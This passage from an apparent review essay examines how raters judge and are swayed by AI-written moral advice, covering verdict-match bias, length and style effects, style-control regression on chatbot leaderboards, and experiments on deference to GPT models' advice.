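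Aharoni and colleagues suggest that raters may have recognised GPT-4's answers by their quality. This is possible, but the raters mostly gave more ordinary explanations. Asked how the answers differed, 70 per cent mentioned word choice, 70 per cent length, 58 per cent how emotional the answers were and 48 per cent how rational. These explanations also call for some caution, because raters gave them only after learning that a computer had written some of the answers. Over a third mentioned grammar, although the researchers had corrected the grammar of both sets.

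### Agreement and belief about the author

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked raters about both authorship and agreement. The article came out in August 2026 but concerns two early GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and Garcia and colleagues warn that newer models might give different results.

The researchers started with 60 scenarios of three types, all often used by psychologists. Some have no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. In the "impersonal" dilemmas, a person can do harm at a distance to prevent a greater harm, for instance by diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. In the "personal" dilemmas, the harm is close up, as when the only way to stop the boxcar is to push somebody off a bridge. Thirty people answered every scenario, and each model answered every scenario 30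 times. Each answer was a yes or no with a written justification. Another 230 people then read about 45 answers each. For each answer, they guessed whether a person or an AI had written it, and said whether they agreed with the yes or no and whether they agreed with the justification.

Raters agreed more with answers actually written by people when nothing moral was at stake and more with those written by models on personal dilemmas, with no clear difference on impersonal ones. But when Garcia and colleagues sorted the same ratings by who the raters *thought* had written the answers, raters agreed more with the supposedly human answers in all three types of scenario. On personal dilemmas, raters could agree more with the models' answers yet less with answers they attributed to a model because they often guessed wrong. They identified the author correctly 64 per cent of the time with text-davinci-002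 and 71 per cent with text-davinci-003.

Garcia and colleagues call the second pattern an anti-AI bias, but raters chose these labels themselves. A rater may mark an answer down because it seems to come from a machine, or may dislike the answer first and then decide that no person would have written it. The Wharton experiment assigned labels at random, and they still shifted people's choices by about seven percentage points. Believed authorship therefore seems likely to have some real effect, but probably a smaller one than the correlation in Garcia and colleagues' study suggests.

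Raters' agreement with the verdicts could also explain why the models did better on personal dilemmas. Most people refuse to push the man off the bridge, and text-davinci-003 was even more reluctant than the human participants to endorse such acts. Of the two models, only text-davinci-003 had a statistically significant lead on these dilemmas. Most raters will agree with a model that consistently rejects such acts, almost regardless of its reasons. Garcia and colleagues favour another explanation, that raters value deliberate reasoning in hard cases. But they acknowledge that they did not classify the answers by moral position, and say future work should examine how position affects agreement.

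The raters' replies could help decide between these explanations, because raters judged the yes-or-no verdict separately from its justification. If they often accepted text-davinci-003's verdict but rejected its reasons, verdict match would be the better explanation. But the main analysis averages the two replies into one score, which is 1 for agreement with both, 0.5 for agreement with one and 0 for neither. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that the rater accepted the verdict but not the reasons, or the reverse.

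Garcia and colleagues also found that the words "lives", "save" and "deaths", which often appear in cost-benefit arguments, predicted that raters would disagree with the verdict, while "murder" predicted that they would agree. Raters also tended to take cost-benefit language as a sign of AI, although the models in the study were no more utilitarian than people.

This fits the finding by Myers and Everett, mentioned earlier, that people expect AI advisers to be utilitarian and trust them less for it. People also distrusted utilitarian advice from human advisers, so part of what looks like aversion to machines is aversion to utilitarian verdicts. But some of the distrust was specific to AI, since even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more in future than they would with a human adviser. A rater might therefore mark down a cost-benefit argument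 twice, once for its conclusion and again because they assume an AI wrote it.

### How verdict match passes for quality

Verdict match does most harm when the rater doesn't notice it. The classic demonstration is Lord, Ross and Lepper's 1979 paper, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. Each of 48 students, half in favour of capital punishment and half against, read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states, but each method supported deterrence for half of the students and opposed it for the rest. Students on both sides thought that the study supporting their view was better conducted and more convincing, and they criticized the other study for weaknesses that they would presumably have found in their own. Psychologists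 call this *biased assimilation*. The students thought they were judging quality rather than expressing agreement, as a rater does when scoring advice for usefulness or thoughtfulness.

Some measures score only whether raters agree with the verdict. In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model that gave short verdicts on everyday acts, and crowdworkers scored whether its verdicts were right. (The model is unrelated to the Delphi method of polling experts.) Since Delphi gave hardly any reasons, there was little else to score. When advice is fuller, ratings also reflect everything else raters notice, and a small effect of agreement with the verdict can be mistaken for better reasoning.

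In a made-up case, two advisers answer the same dilemmas with equally good reasoning and writing. On every dilemma, 70 per cent of raters hold the majority view and 30 per cent hold the opposite one. Raters give an answer 5.5 out of 7 if they agree with its verdict and 4.5 if they disagree. The first adviser sides with the majority on 90 per cent of the dilemmas and the second on 60 per cent.

The first adviser's verdict can match the rater's in two ways. Both can side with the majority (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63) or both with the minority (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03), so they agree 66 per cent of the time. The second adviser agrees with the rater 54 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3).

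| Adviser | Matches the rater's verdict | Score when it matches | Score when it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the majority on 90% of dilemmas | 66% | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.16 |
| Sides with the majority on 60% of dilemmas | 54% | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.04 |

The first adviser comes out 0.12 of a point ahead without reasoning any better. In the Wharton pilot, GPT-4 led Appiah by 0.11.

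Agreement with the verdict affects forced choices in the same way. If raters who see both answers always pick the one they agree with when the verdicts differ, and choose at random when the verdicts are the same, the first adviser gets 56 per cent of the choices. This is close to the 57 per cent that GPT-4 got in the pilot.

The resemblance doesn't show that verdict match produced the Wharton result. The lead of 0.11 was small enough to be chance, and nobody has published how often GPT-4 or Appiah sided with the majority of raters. If they did so equally often, verdict match would not have favoured either of them. If Appiah did so more often, it would have hidden part of GPT-4's real advantage. The effect also depends on the assumed values, since it equals the bonus for agreement, times the difference between the advisers' rates of siding with the majority (0.3), times the difference between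 the majority's and the minority's share of raters (0.4). With a bonus of half a point, the effect falls to 0.06. With the full bonus but raters split 55 to 45, it falls to 0.03.

### Taking the verdict out of the score

The easiest precaution is to ask raters, before they read any answers, what they would advise. Asking afterwards would not distinguish raters whom an answer persuaded from those who already agreed with it. Aharoni and colleagues and Garcia and colleagues both asked about agreement only after people had read the answers.

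Raters who have just given their own verdict may defend that verdict more stubbornly. Researchers could collect the verdicts a week earlier, among questions about other dilemmas. Or they could ask only half of the raters in advance and see whether that half gives different scores.

Once the verdicts are recorded, researchers can compare the two advisers separately among raters who agreed with them and among raters who didn't. In the made-up case, both advisers score 5.5 with raters who agree and 4.5 with raters who don't, so the lead of 0.12 disappears. With real data, researchers should also compare the advisers within a single dilemma where possible, because an adviser's unpopular verdicts may fall on harder cases. The clearest evidence comes from dilemmas on which both advisers give the same verdict.

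Ratings from people who disagreed with the verdict are probably more informative. If raters think the brother should keep quiet but still give a high mark to an answer that tells him to speak, they value something in it other than agreement with their own opinion. That may be only the prose, and a panel may react differently when the same adviser argues for the opposite verdict.

In a stronger version of the test, each adviser makes the best case for the verdict the rater rejects. Raters who think the brother should tell his sister would read two cases for silence and say which is better. Neither answer matches the rater's verdict, so agreement with it can't favour either adviser. Debating judges do something similar when they score a speech for a motion they oppose, and it takes some practice. But this test measures only how well an adviser argues for a verdict somebody else picked, and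 the brother also needs an adviser that picks well. A study that used it would still need to include ordinary advice, where the advisers choose the verdict themselves.

### When agreement is evidence

A defender of the panels could object that raters' agreement with the verdict, treated so far as distorting their ratings, may be a sign that the advice is good. If 70 of 100 people who have each thought about a dilemma reach the same answer, an adviser that agrees with them may have got something right.

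This objection rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If a question has a right answer and each voter independently has a better than even chance of finding it, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. When each person is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84 per cent of the time, and in a group of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But when each person is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows, and in a group of 1,001 it is almost certain to be wrong.

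So the objection holds when raters form their views independently and people like them usually get that kind of question right. It is strongest for conventions. Whether a T-shirt at a funeral is disrespectful depends largely on what people at funerals think of it, so a large sample of opinion nearly settles the question. The objection also holds for armed robbery, although that case can be judged without a panel. It is much weaker for the brother, because the strangers all lack the same facts about his sister and so will tend to err in the same direction.

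Independent judgments are hard to get. If a thousand people absorbed a view from the same films and columns, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of a thousand people who reached it independently. Raters who have just read the same answer are not independent at all, so a researcher who wants evidence from independent agreement should use the verdicts they gave before reading it.

Rewarding agreement can rank the better adviser second even when the majority is usually right. Suppose the majority is right on 80 per cent of the dilemmas in the made-up case. A third adviser sides with the majority on exactly those dilemmas and against it on the rest, so it is always right. It matches raters 62 per cent of the time and averages 5.12. The adviser that sides with the majority on 90 per cent of the dilemmas must be wrong on at least 10 per cent of them, but it averages 5.16.

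## Length, fluency and confidence in ratings of advice

The Wharton team kept GPT-4's answers about as long as Appiah's, so its comparison can't show how much extra length raises an answer's ratings. Without a length limit, GPT-4 writes much more than most columnists, and one pair of surveys measured its lead in ratings both with and without the extra words.

### Fifty questions from ten columns

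In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took five questions at random from each of ten columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners, Ask a Manager and The Ethicist. They asked GPT-4 to respond to each question, without further instructions, and kept its first answer. They recruited 404 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read one question with two unlabelled answers, GPT-4's and the columnist's, and said which was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and which was better.

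GPT-4 won clearly on all five questions, but it had written about twice as much as the columnist, averaging 281 words against 142. So the researchers gave GPT-4 the columnist's word count as a limit and ran a second survey with 401 people. Its answers now averaged 143 words, and it won on all five questions again.

Howe and colleagues plot the winning shares without printing the figures, but those for the second survey can be calculated from the test statistics. About 77 per cent of participants found GPT-4's answer more complete, 75 per cent more balanced, 74 per cent more helpful, 73 per cent better and 69 per cent more empathetic. For the first survey, the same calculation gives only minimum shares of about 77 per cent for "better" and 76 per cent for "more empathetic". Most of GPT-4's lead therefore didn't depend on length. The extra length may have added a few points, and perhaps more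 for empathy, though with 400 people per survey a gap of four points could easily be chance.

GPT-4 did best on completeness, which is odd because its answers were no longer than the columnist's. It may have covered more considerations in the same space, since columnists use some of their words for jokes and scolding. Or participants may have based all five ratings on one overall impression, as may have happened in the study by Aharoni and colleagues.

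The word limit equalized length but not warmth or fluency. Howe and colleagues describe the columnists as trying to be empathetic, which seems doubtful for some of the ten. Someone who writes to Miss Manners or The Ethicist mostly wants to know what is proper or right, and the columnist also has to entertain other readers.

Participants could not tell which answer came from a computer (54 per cent guessed correctly in the first survey and 49 per cent in the second). Yet when Howe and colleagues asked participants who should answer a question of their own, 77 per cent chose a human in the first survey and 85 per cent in the second. If 73 per cent preferred GPT-4's answer and 85 per cent wanted a human adviser, at least 58 per cent did both. Howe and colleagues suggest that people might have been more willing to consult a computer if they had known which answer was the computer's. That is possible,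 but this was also the only question that participants answered as advice-seekers instead of raters.

### Edited Reddit comments

*When AI Gives Advice*, the study in which GPT-5 scored slightly below GPT-4o, used 161 raters with more practice at giving advice, in jobs such as teaching, human resources, career coaching and therapy. The paper calls them experts but says they may not technically be. Each rater read two posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline and rated four unlabelled replies per post: the forum's top-voted comment, another well-liked comment, and replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5. They rated both models' replies above both comments for effectiveness, clarity, supportiveness and fit to the person's situation. They also thought GPT-4o was more intent on pleasing the person than the commenters were.

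A follow-up tested how much of this advantage a human comment could gain from editing. For 25 of the posts, GPT-5 produced two edited versions of each top-voted comment and each GPT-4o reply. One was based on its own assessment of what was missing, and the other on notes from the first group of raters, who had each named one thing they would change. Another 49 people with similar jobs then ranked the four versions.

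| Version | Rank for "best overall" | Rank for long-term benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comment, GPT-5's own edits | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o reply, GPT-5's own edits | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o reply, edits from raters' notes | 3 | 2 |
| Reddit comment, edits from raters' notes | 4 | 4 |

The study can't show whether raters' notes led GPT-5 to make worse edits or only shorter ones. The original comments averaged 113 words. GPT-5's own edits brought that average to 317, although the prompt asked for minimal changes, while the versions based on raters' notes had to stay within 15 per cent of the original length and averaged 120. The researchers deliberately left the lengths unmatched to imitate how people would really use such a tool.

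One post came from a 31-year-old man with no job and few friends but in good physical shape. The top comment told him, in 22 words, to become a fitness instructor. GPT-5's edit kept this and added that he could email a gym, shadow a trainer, get a cheap resuscitation certificate and coach one friend for free. It also gave him a crisis line. Most of the added text was advice he could use. GPT-4o's reply was also far longer than the comment, but apart from a suggestion about personal training, its advice would suit almost anyone on the forum. It told him to set small goals, build a routine, reconnect with people and consider therapy.

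A small check on 20 newer posts fits this contrast. GPT-4o led the top comments by 1.7 points out of 7 on clarity and thoroughness, but by only 0.9 on tailoring advice to the person. The raters were three of the paper's own authors, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that GPT-4o's lead was largest on a quality that length and tidy layout can improve.

### How style raises a score

A longer answer can mention more considerations, and a panel rewards this more than a single advice-seeker would. Suppose ten considerations bear on whether the brother should tell his sister, and each rater cares mainly about one of them. An answer that covers six will please about twice as many raters as an answer that covers three. The brother gains only from the considerations that apply to his sister.

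Raters may also treat length as a sign of effort, regardless of content. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), visitors asked a question and voted between answers from two unnamed chatbots. Most of the chatbots were small models that AI agents had trained for the study. The longer answer won 72 per cent of the decisive votes, though some of the winning answers presumably came from better models that also wrote more. Automated judges show a similar preference. When language models ranked medical answers in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a doubling of length was associated with a gain of 1.3 places.

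People seem to mistake some of the ease of reading fluent text for truth. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh showed participants unfamiliar sayings and asked how accurately each described human behaviour. Participants rated "woes unite foes" as more accurate than "woes unite enemies", which makes the same claim without the rhyme. The effect shrank when the researchers told participants to separate the wording from the content.

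*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the effect of confidence by having language models write more and less assertive answers. Assertiveness changed how many factual errors raters thought they saw, even though they had been asked to check for them. An assertive answer to the brother might be "You must tell her this week." A more honest one might be "I would probably tell her, but I have heard only your side." The second is more accurate about what the adviser knows, but a panel could easily mark it down as vague.

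Ratings are also used to train models. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict people's preferences and scores the language model's outputs during training. Most of the improvement in those scores came from longer outputs, and a reward for length alone reproduced most of the training's benefits. Hosking and his co-authors found preliminary evidence that such training also makes models more assertive. These results concern models from 2023, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) still finds a length bias in reward models.

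That paper also defines the problem sensibly. It uses mathematics questions, because a correct solution can grow much longer without becoming more correct. The aim is for length to make no difference between equally correct solutions, so a longer solution can still win by being right. Moral advice has no answer key, but an editor can apply a rougher test by shortening the long answer until any further cut would lose a fact, a reason, a warning or an instruction. Whatever the editor removes is padding, except perhaps some of the reassurance.

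### Matching and rewriting

The simplest remedy is to match lengths. Researchers can set a word limit, as Howe and colleagues did, or keep the original answers and look only at pairs where the favoured adviser did not write more. *SAGA* (2026), which describes a way of training language models in Nordic languages, takes the second approach. When native speakers had a preference between the trained model's Icelandic text and the untrained model's, they chose the trained model's 78 per cent of the time overall, and 77 per cent where it was no longer than the other text. This approach leaves little data, in this case 19 pairs. The remaining pairs may also be unusual, since a model that normally writes long answers may write a short one because the question is easy.

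Rewriting can control for tone and fluency as well as length. A researcher takes a model's answer to the brother and a friend's answer, and has each rewritten in the other's style without changing the verdict or reasons. This produces four texts, each rated by a different group. In the made-up results below, each figure is the share of raters who approve.

| | In the model's style | In the friend's style |
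|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict and reasons | 80% | 65% |
| The friend's verdict and reasons | 70% | 55% |

The model's style adds 15 points whoever supplied the content, and its content adds 10 points in either style. A study that compared only the two original answers would have found a 25-point lead, all of which might have been attributed to better advice.

It is hard to change a text's style without changing its content. GPT-5, for example, added new advice to the Reddit comments when asked only to polish them lightly. Someone who doesn't know which version is which should therefore list the reasons and instructions in each text, and the researcher should discard any pair whose lists differ.

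### Style control by regression

Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by votes can't rewrite every answer, so they adjust the votes afterwards. Dubois and colleagues published a correction for length in 2024. Chatbot Arena (now Arena.ai), the best-known of these leaderboards, adapted it the same year to cover formatting too. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) states the question this correction is meant to answer: "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?"

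The usual formula is

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two advisers. Each z is the difference between their answers on one feature of style, such as length or the amount of bold text, and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. The function σ turns the total into a probability, so that a total of zero means a 50 per cent chance and a positive total means that A is the favourite. The calculation has three steps:

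1. Measure the style differences in every pair. For length, leaderboards often use (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), so that 50 extra words count for more when both answers are short. With the average lengths from Howe's first survey, this is (281 − 142) / (281 + 142), or about 0.33. (Leaderboards also rescale each feature by how much it varies across pairs.)
2. Find the values of β and γ that, taken together, make the observed votes most probable.
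3. Set every z to zero and calculate the chance of winning from β_A − β_B alone.

Suppose a model beats a columnist 75 per cent of the time with that difference in length, which corresponds to a total of 1.10 inside the brackets. If the votes imply a weight of 1.5 for length (an invented figure), length contributes 1.5 × 0.33, or about 0.49. That leaves 0.61, so at equal length the model would win 65 per cent of the time.

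A study of moral advice could account for verdict match by adding one term to the same formula. The term would equal 1 when only A's verdict matches the rater's prior verdict, −1 when only B's does, and 0 otherwise.

A preference for longer answers distorts a comparison only when one side's answers tend to be longer. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) applied a simple version of the formula, with length as the only feature, to reward models on questions about utilitarianism. Every model preferred longer candidate answers, but correcting for this changed their accuracy by no more than 0.03.

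The regression also requires pairs in which length and adviser vary separately. If the model's answer were always exactly twice as long as the columnist's, any division of the 1.10 between strength and length would fit the votes equally well. Howe's first survey probably comes close to this, so the second survey was more useful than a statistical correction would have been.

### What the corrections remove

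When a preference survives style control, the measured features can't fully explain it. Warmth, a confident tone or verdict match could still explain the rest, because the effects of anything the researchers did not measure end up in β. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) warn in *What Wins a Vote?* against reading β as pure skill. They analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government, and found that the choice of features to control for matters a good deal. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text went with 20 per cent better odds of winning when they controlled only for formatting, and with 11 per cent better odds once they added length and language. (An 11 per cent improvement in the odds turns an even chance into about 53 per cent.) Length went with 8 per cent better odds and a more varied vocabulary with 17 per cent, while standard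 readability formulas added almost nothing.

When the researchers split the votes by type of task, bold text had its largest association in requests for advice, where the same increase went with 39 per cent better odds, which would raise an even chance to 58 per cent. That estimate is only suggestive, because it comes from about 2,600 votes that the researchers sorted with keyword rules they had not validated. The link with bold text was also about four times as strong when people voted after a single answer as after a longer conversation. The conversation itself may not explain the difference, since people choose whether to continue. But the advice panels all judge single answers, the setting where presentation seems to matter most.

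The opposite worry is that style control removes credit for real quality. Suppose a long answer to the brother uses 30 words to ask whether his sister has ever said what she would want, and these may be the most useful words in it. The regression deducts as much for them as for 30 words of sympathy, because γ is an average over useful and useless words. It therefore deducts too much from a thorough adviser and too little from one that pads its answers.

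Two results from the French arena support this worry, though neither settles it. Among short answers, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 45 per cent better odds of winning, compared with 6 per cent among long ones. This would make sense if the first few hundred words usually contain the substance, but voters may instead assume that a very short answer is lazy. Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with seven tests of ability that don't depend on votes, such as science and coding problems. If style control removed only bias, it should have made the ranking agree better with these tests. Adjusting for formatting made it agree slightly less well with all seven, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

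An experiment with lawyers comes closest to separating the two explanations. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to an excellent, good or intermediate standard. The lawyers usually preferred the better document, but it was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of pairs. The researchers then kept the excellent documents, had the model write new, longer versions of the weaker ones, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. The excellent document won 70.3 per cent of these comparisons the first time and 43.7 per cent the second.

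Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of length by assuming that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is its advantage from length and Q is its advantage from everything else, then 50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7. L is therefore 13.3 points and Q is 7.0, so length accounts for about two thirds of the original lead, with a wide interval of roughly 44 to 94 per cent.

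The lawyers were judging work in their own field, yet more often than not they preferred a longer document of supposedly lower quality to the excellent one. The longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, and Yang and colleagues say that their estimate can't separate a bias towards length from real substance. But in the original comparisons, the lawyers favoured the longer document about as often when it was a few hundred words longer as when it was a thousand words longer. This points towards bias, because more analysis should have counted for more, unless the additional pages had little in them.

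For moral advice, researchers could also count the relevant considerations in each answer and add that count to the regression as a separate term. The weight on length would then mostly reflect words that add no new consideration, and a thorough answer would keep the credit for what it covers. But someone has to decide which considerations are relevant to the brother's case, and in a simple count a bad reason would count as much as a good one.

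## Moral advice argued in both directions

Correcting ratings for length and formatting doesn't show whether people use the reasons in an answer at all. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, a set of three experiments with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. They had the model argue for opposite answers to the same dilemma, and also replaced its reasons with nonsense. They measured how people rated the advice separately from how much it changed their judgments.

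### Two answers about a laptop

In one dilemma, someone promises to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side. The altruistic advice was to keep the promise, for the sake of trust and integrity and because the uncle's gratitude would bring more joy than the money. The egoistic advice was to sell online, with a list of uses for the extra $100 and a prediction that the uncle would see "a smart financial move". The two passages are similarly polished, and GPT-4o had no basis for either claim about feelings. But the egoistic passage never mentions the promise, the main reason not to sell online.

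In Study 1, 189 people in the UK read six everyday dilemmas, with advice that was either always altruistic or always egoistic. Landes and colleagues attributed the advice to ChatGPT-4o or to "Frederick Shields", supposedly a philosopher with a PhD. After each dilemma, participants moved a slider between the two options to show what they thought should be done. They also rated the advice on a 100-point scale.

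People rated the altruistic advice 78.9 on average and the egoistic advice 39.2. Those who read the egoistic version still set the slider about 13 to 15 points out of 100 closer to the egoistic end than those who read the altruistic version. Attributing the advice to a philosopher or a chatbot made no clear difference to the slider or to the rating of the advice, although people thought the philosopher more reliable than the chatbot.

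The ratings are a problem for a simple version of the sceptical reading, on which raters approve of any well-argued advice. One model wrote both sets of passages in the same format, yet raters scored the egoistic set half as high as the other. They may have noticed that the egoistic case was worse argued, or they may have preferred advice that matched their own verdict, since most people think that promises matter. Study 1 can't separate these explanations because nobody gave a verdict before reading the advice.

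Study 1 also had no group without advice, so the altruistic passages could have caused the whole difference on the slider. If so, nobody in Study 1 followed advice they disliked. Among people who thought they were reading ChatGPT, the direction of the advice made a statistically significant difference in only three of the six dilemmas. Landes and colleagues used two of those three, the laptop dilemma and one about a used car, in their later experiments, so those experiments probably overstate how easily advice moves people on everyday questions.

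### An adviser with a bad record

In Study 2, 490 people first gave their own verdict on one of these two dilemmas, then tried "AdviceAI", which the researchers presented as their own experimental system. It was actually GPT-4o, instructed to give half the participants useful advice and the other half advice that only looked useful. When one participant in the second group asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plant.

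Every participant then saw AdviceAI recommend one side of their original dilemma, using the wording of the Study 1 passages, and gave their verdict again. The changes below are sums of coefficients from the article's regression table. Ratings and verdicts both run from −50 to 50.

| AdviceAI's earlier advice | Its quality rating at the end | Shift after altruistic advice | Shift after egoistic advice |
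|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 30.5 | 6.2 points towards altruism | 17.6 points towards egoism |
| Absurd | 0.6 | 11.5 points towards altruism | 17.6 points towards egoism |

A bad record lowered AdviceAI's rating by 30 points but did not detectably reduce its influence. People who had received the absurd advice rated it at −33.4 before the final passage and 34 points higher afterwards, and that one sensible paragraph probably accounted for most of the gain. An Ethicist panel that sees a single answer to each letter would presumably be just as forgiving.

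Participants rated AdviceAI lower when it gave egoistic advice (by roughly 12 points, judging from the published test statistics), but they moved further. Landes and colleagues report an average change of 22.2 points after egoistic advice and 14.8 after altruistic advice. These averages ignore direction, so a person who moved ten points away from the advice counts the same as one who moved ten points towards it. The shifts in the table account for direction and are smaller, but those after egoistic advice are still about twice as large on average as those after altruistic advice.

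People had more room to move toward egoism, so a larger shift in that direction doesn't show that the egoistic advice was more persuasive. In Study 3, most participants started at about 25 on average. If the people in Study 2 started from the same place, they had 25 points left on the altruistic side and 75 on the egoistic side. Altruistic advice would then have moved them about a third of the way to its end of the scale, and egoistic advice less than a quarter of the way to the other end. Anyone who started at 50, the altruistic end, couldn't have become more altruistic.

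Study 2 adds evidence that the egoistic advice changed people's answers. No group answered twice without advice, so some of the 17.6-point shift towards egoism could be drift. But drift would affect both groups alike, and the two groups ended up 24 to 29 points further apart than they began. The altruistic advice could explain that whole increase only if people had drifted almost 18 points towards egoism for no apparent reason.

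### Deference and reasons

Someone who changes their mind after reading advice may have found its reasons convincing, or may have adopted the verdict because an adviser gave it. Philosophers call the second *deference*, and the two can mix. Deferring to a physicist about states of matter is sensible, but many philosophers find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because an ethics professor says so, partly because a person who defers gains no moral understanding of their own. Some advocates of artificial moral advisers are less worried because they think deferring to an adviser that is reliably better at ethics gets better results.

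Reflective endorsement raises a more practical problem. Suppose the brother decides to tell his sister about the affair only because a model recommended it. If his friend then suggests letting the husband confess first, the brother has no reasons of his own to weigh against that and can only ask the model again.

Study 3 tested which of the two had been happening. All 663 participants encountered the useful AdviceAI and received an egoistic recommendation at the end. Only the accompanying text varied. One group saw GPT-4o's original reasons. Another saw a plain recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, to keep the length about the same. The third saw absurd reasons: laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated at $200, and fortune-telling squirrels predict that selling for more will make the seller a legend.

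| What came with the recommendation | Average shift |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's original reasons | About 10 points towards egoism |
| A restatement of the dilemma | 6.9 points towards egoism |
| Absurd reasons | 6.9 points towards altruism |

(The figure of about 10 follows from the combined average the article gives for the first two groups.) The difference between the original reasons and the restatement was not significant. Landes and colleagues conclude that people deferred only to advice that passed a quick check for obvious faults, a heuristic they call "seems good enough".

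That fits the contrast with Study 2, where nonsense about *other* problems did not reduce AdviceAI's influence. People seem to have judged the passage they were reading rather than the adviser. The absurd reasons pushed people the opposite way. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this effect and advise caution about it. Perhaps participants took the squirrels as a sign that the recommendation was wrong, or were annoyed.

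However, the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of the reasons, which weakens the case for deference. By a calculation from the published statistics, the original reasons added about 3 points to the effect of the bare recommendation, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −1 to +7 points. If the true figure were 7 points, the reasons would have mattered as much as the recommendation.

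The reasons were also poor. Study 3 used only the egoistic passages, which averaged 39.2 in Study 1, and readers already know that $100 is useful. Good advice often raises something the reader had missed, such as what the sister once said about hearing bad news from family. The laptop experiment can't show how people would respond to advice like that.

The restatement also repeats that the laptop could sell for $300, which is the main reason to sell it online. A participant who read "I recommend" and then saw the $300 again might have reconsidered and decided that the money mattered more than they had thought. That participant would have changed their verdict by weighing a reason, even though the advice was a bare recommendation. To rule this out, researchers would need a dilemma in which the adviser knows a reason that the reader doesn't, and a version of the advice that leaves that reason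 out.

### Pushing a man off a bridge, with and without an argument

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) had already reported a similar result for trolley problems with an older model. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, when it ran on GPT-3.5, the researchers asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They reworded the question from one conversation to the next, and ChatGPT argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed people one of its answers with a version of the dilemma involving either a switch or a man on a bridge.

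Most people normally refuse to push the man. Among participants who read advice from an unnamed "moral advisor", 72 per cent thought it right to push him if the advice favoured doing so and 17 per cent if the advice opposed it. When ChatGPT was named as the source, the shares were 63 and 25 per cent. Asked afterwards, 80 per cent of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. But the judgments they said they would have made also leaned towards the advice they had read, so they seem to have underestimated its effect.

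Krügel and colleagues may have overestimated the effect. As planned in advance, they analysed only the 767 of 1,851 people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. If people who ignored the advice were also more likely to forget it, those who remained would be more easily swayed than the full sample.

*Justification optional* was a follow-up to this study. Krügel and colleagues cut the argument from some of the answers, leaving only the recommendation, and people accepted the advice just as readily. The figures for the bridge dilemma come from the follow-up's preprint, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025).

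| Named source | Argument included | Think it right to push, after advice in favour | Think it right to push, after advice against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The arguments did make the advice seem more plausible, by about two thirds of a point on a scale from 0 to 6. The answers were not matched for length, but that hardly matters because the shorter ones worked just as well. Krügel and colleagues suggest that moral dilemmas are unpleasant and any advice offers a way out.

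They also suspect that people follow the advice first and find it plausible afterwards. Their evidence is that people who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its plausibility at 4.31, while people who followed the same words from a moral advisor rated it at 3.79. But this comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice. Someone who thinks little of chatbots may follow one only when they find its advice especially convincing. Among all participants, the gap was much smaller (3.95 against 3.76).

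Advice influences some kinds of decisions less than others. In a University of Regensburg dissertation, Wolff found that AI advice was about as influential as human advice across nine dilemmas about sacrificing people. But in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found that decisions based on negative emotions were particularly hard to influence. If this holds generally, a man who has just learned of his brother-in-law's affair might be harder to influence than a stranger thinking about a laptop.

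### Approval and persuasion as different quantities

AdviceAI's better record and the arguments in the bridge experiment both raised ratings, but neither detectably increased the advice's influence. So approval doesn't measure persuasiveness, at least for short advice on these dilemmas. If it did, the sensible AdviceAI should have moved people much further than the one that recommended potted plants. This counts against the sceptical reading, taken literally.

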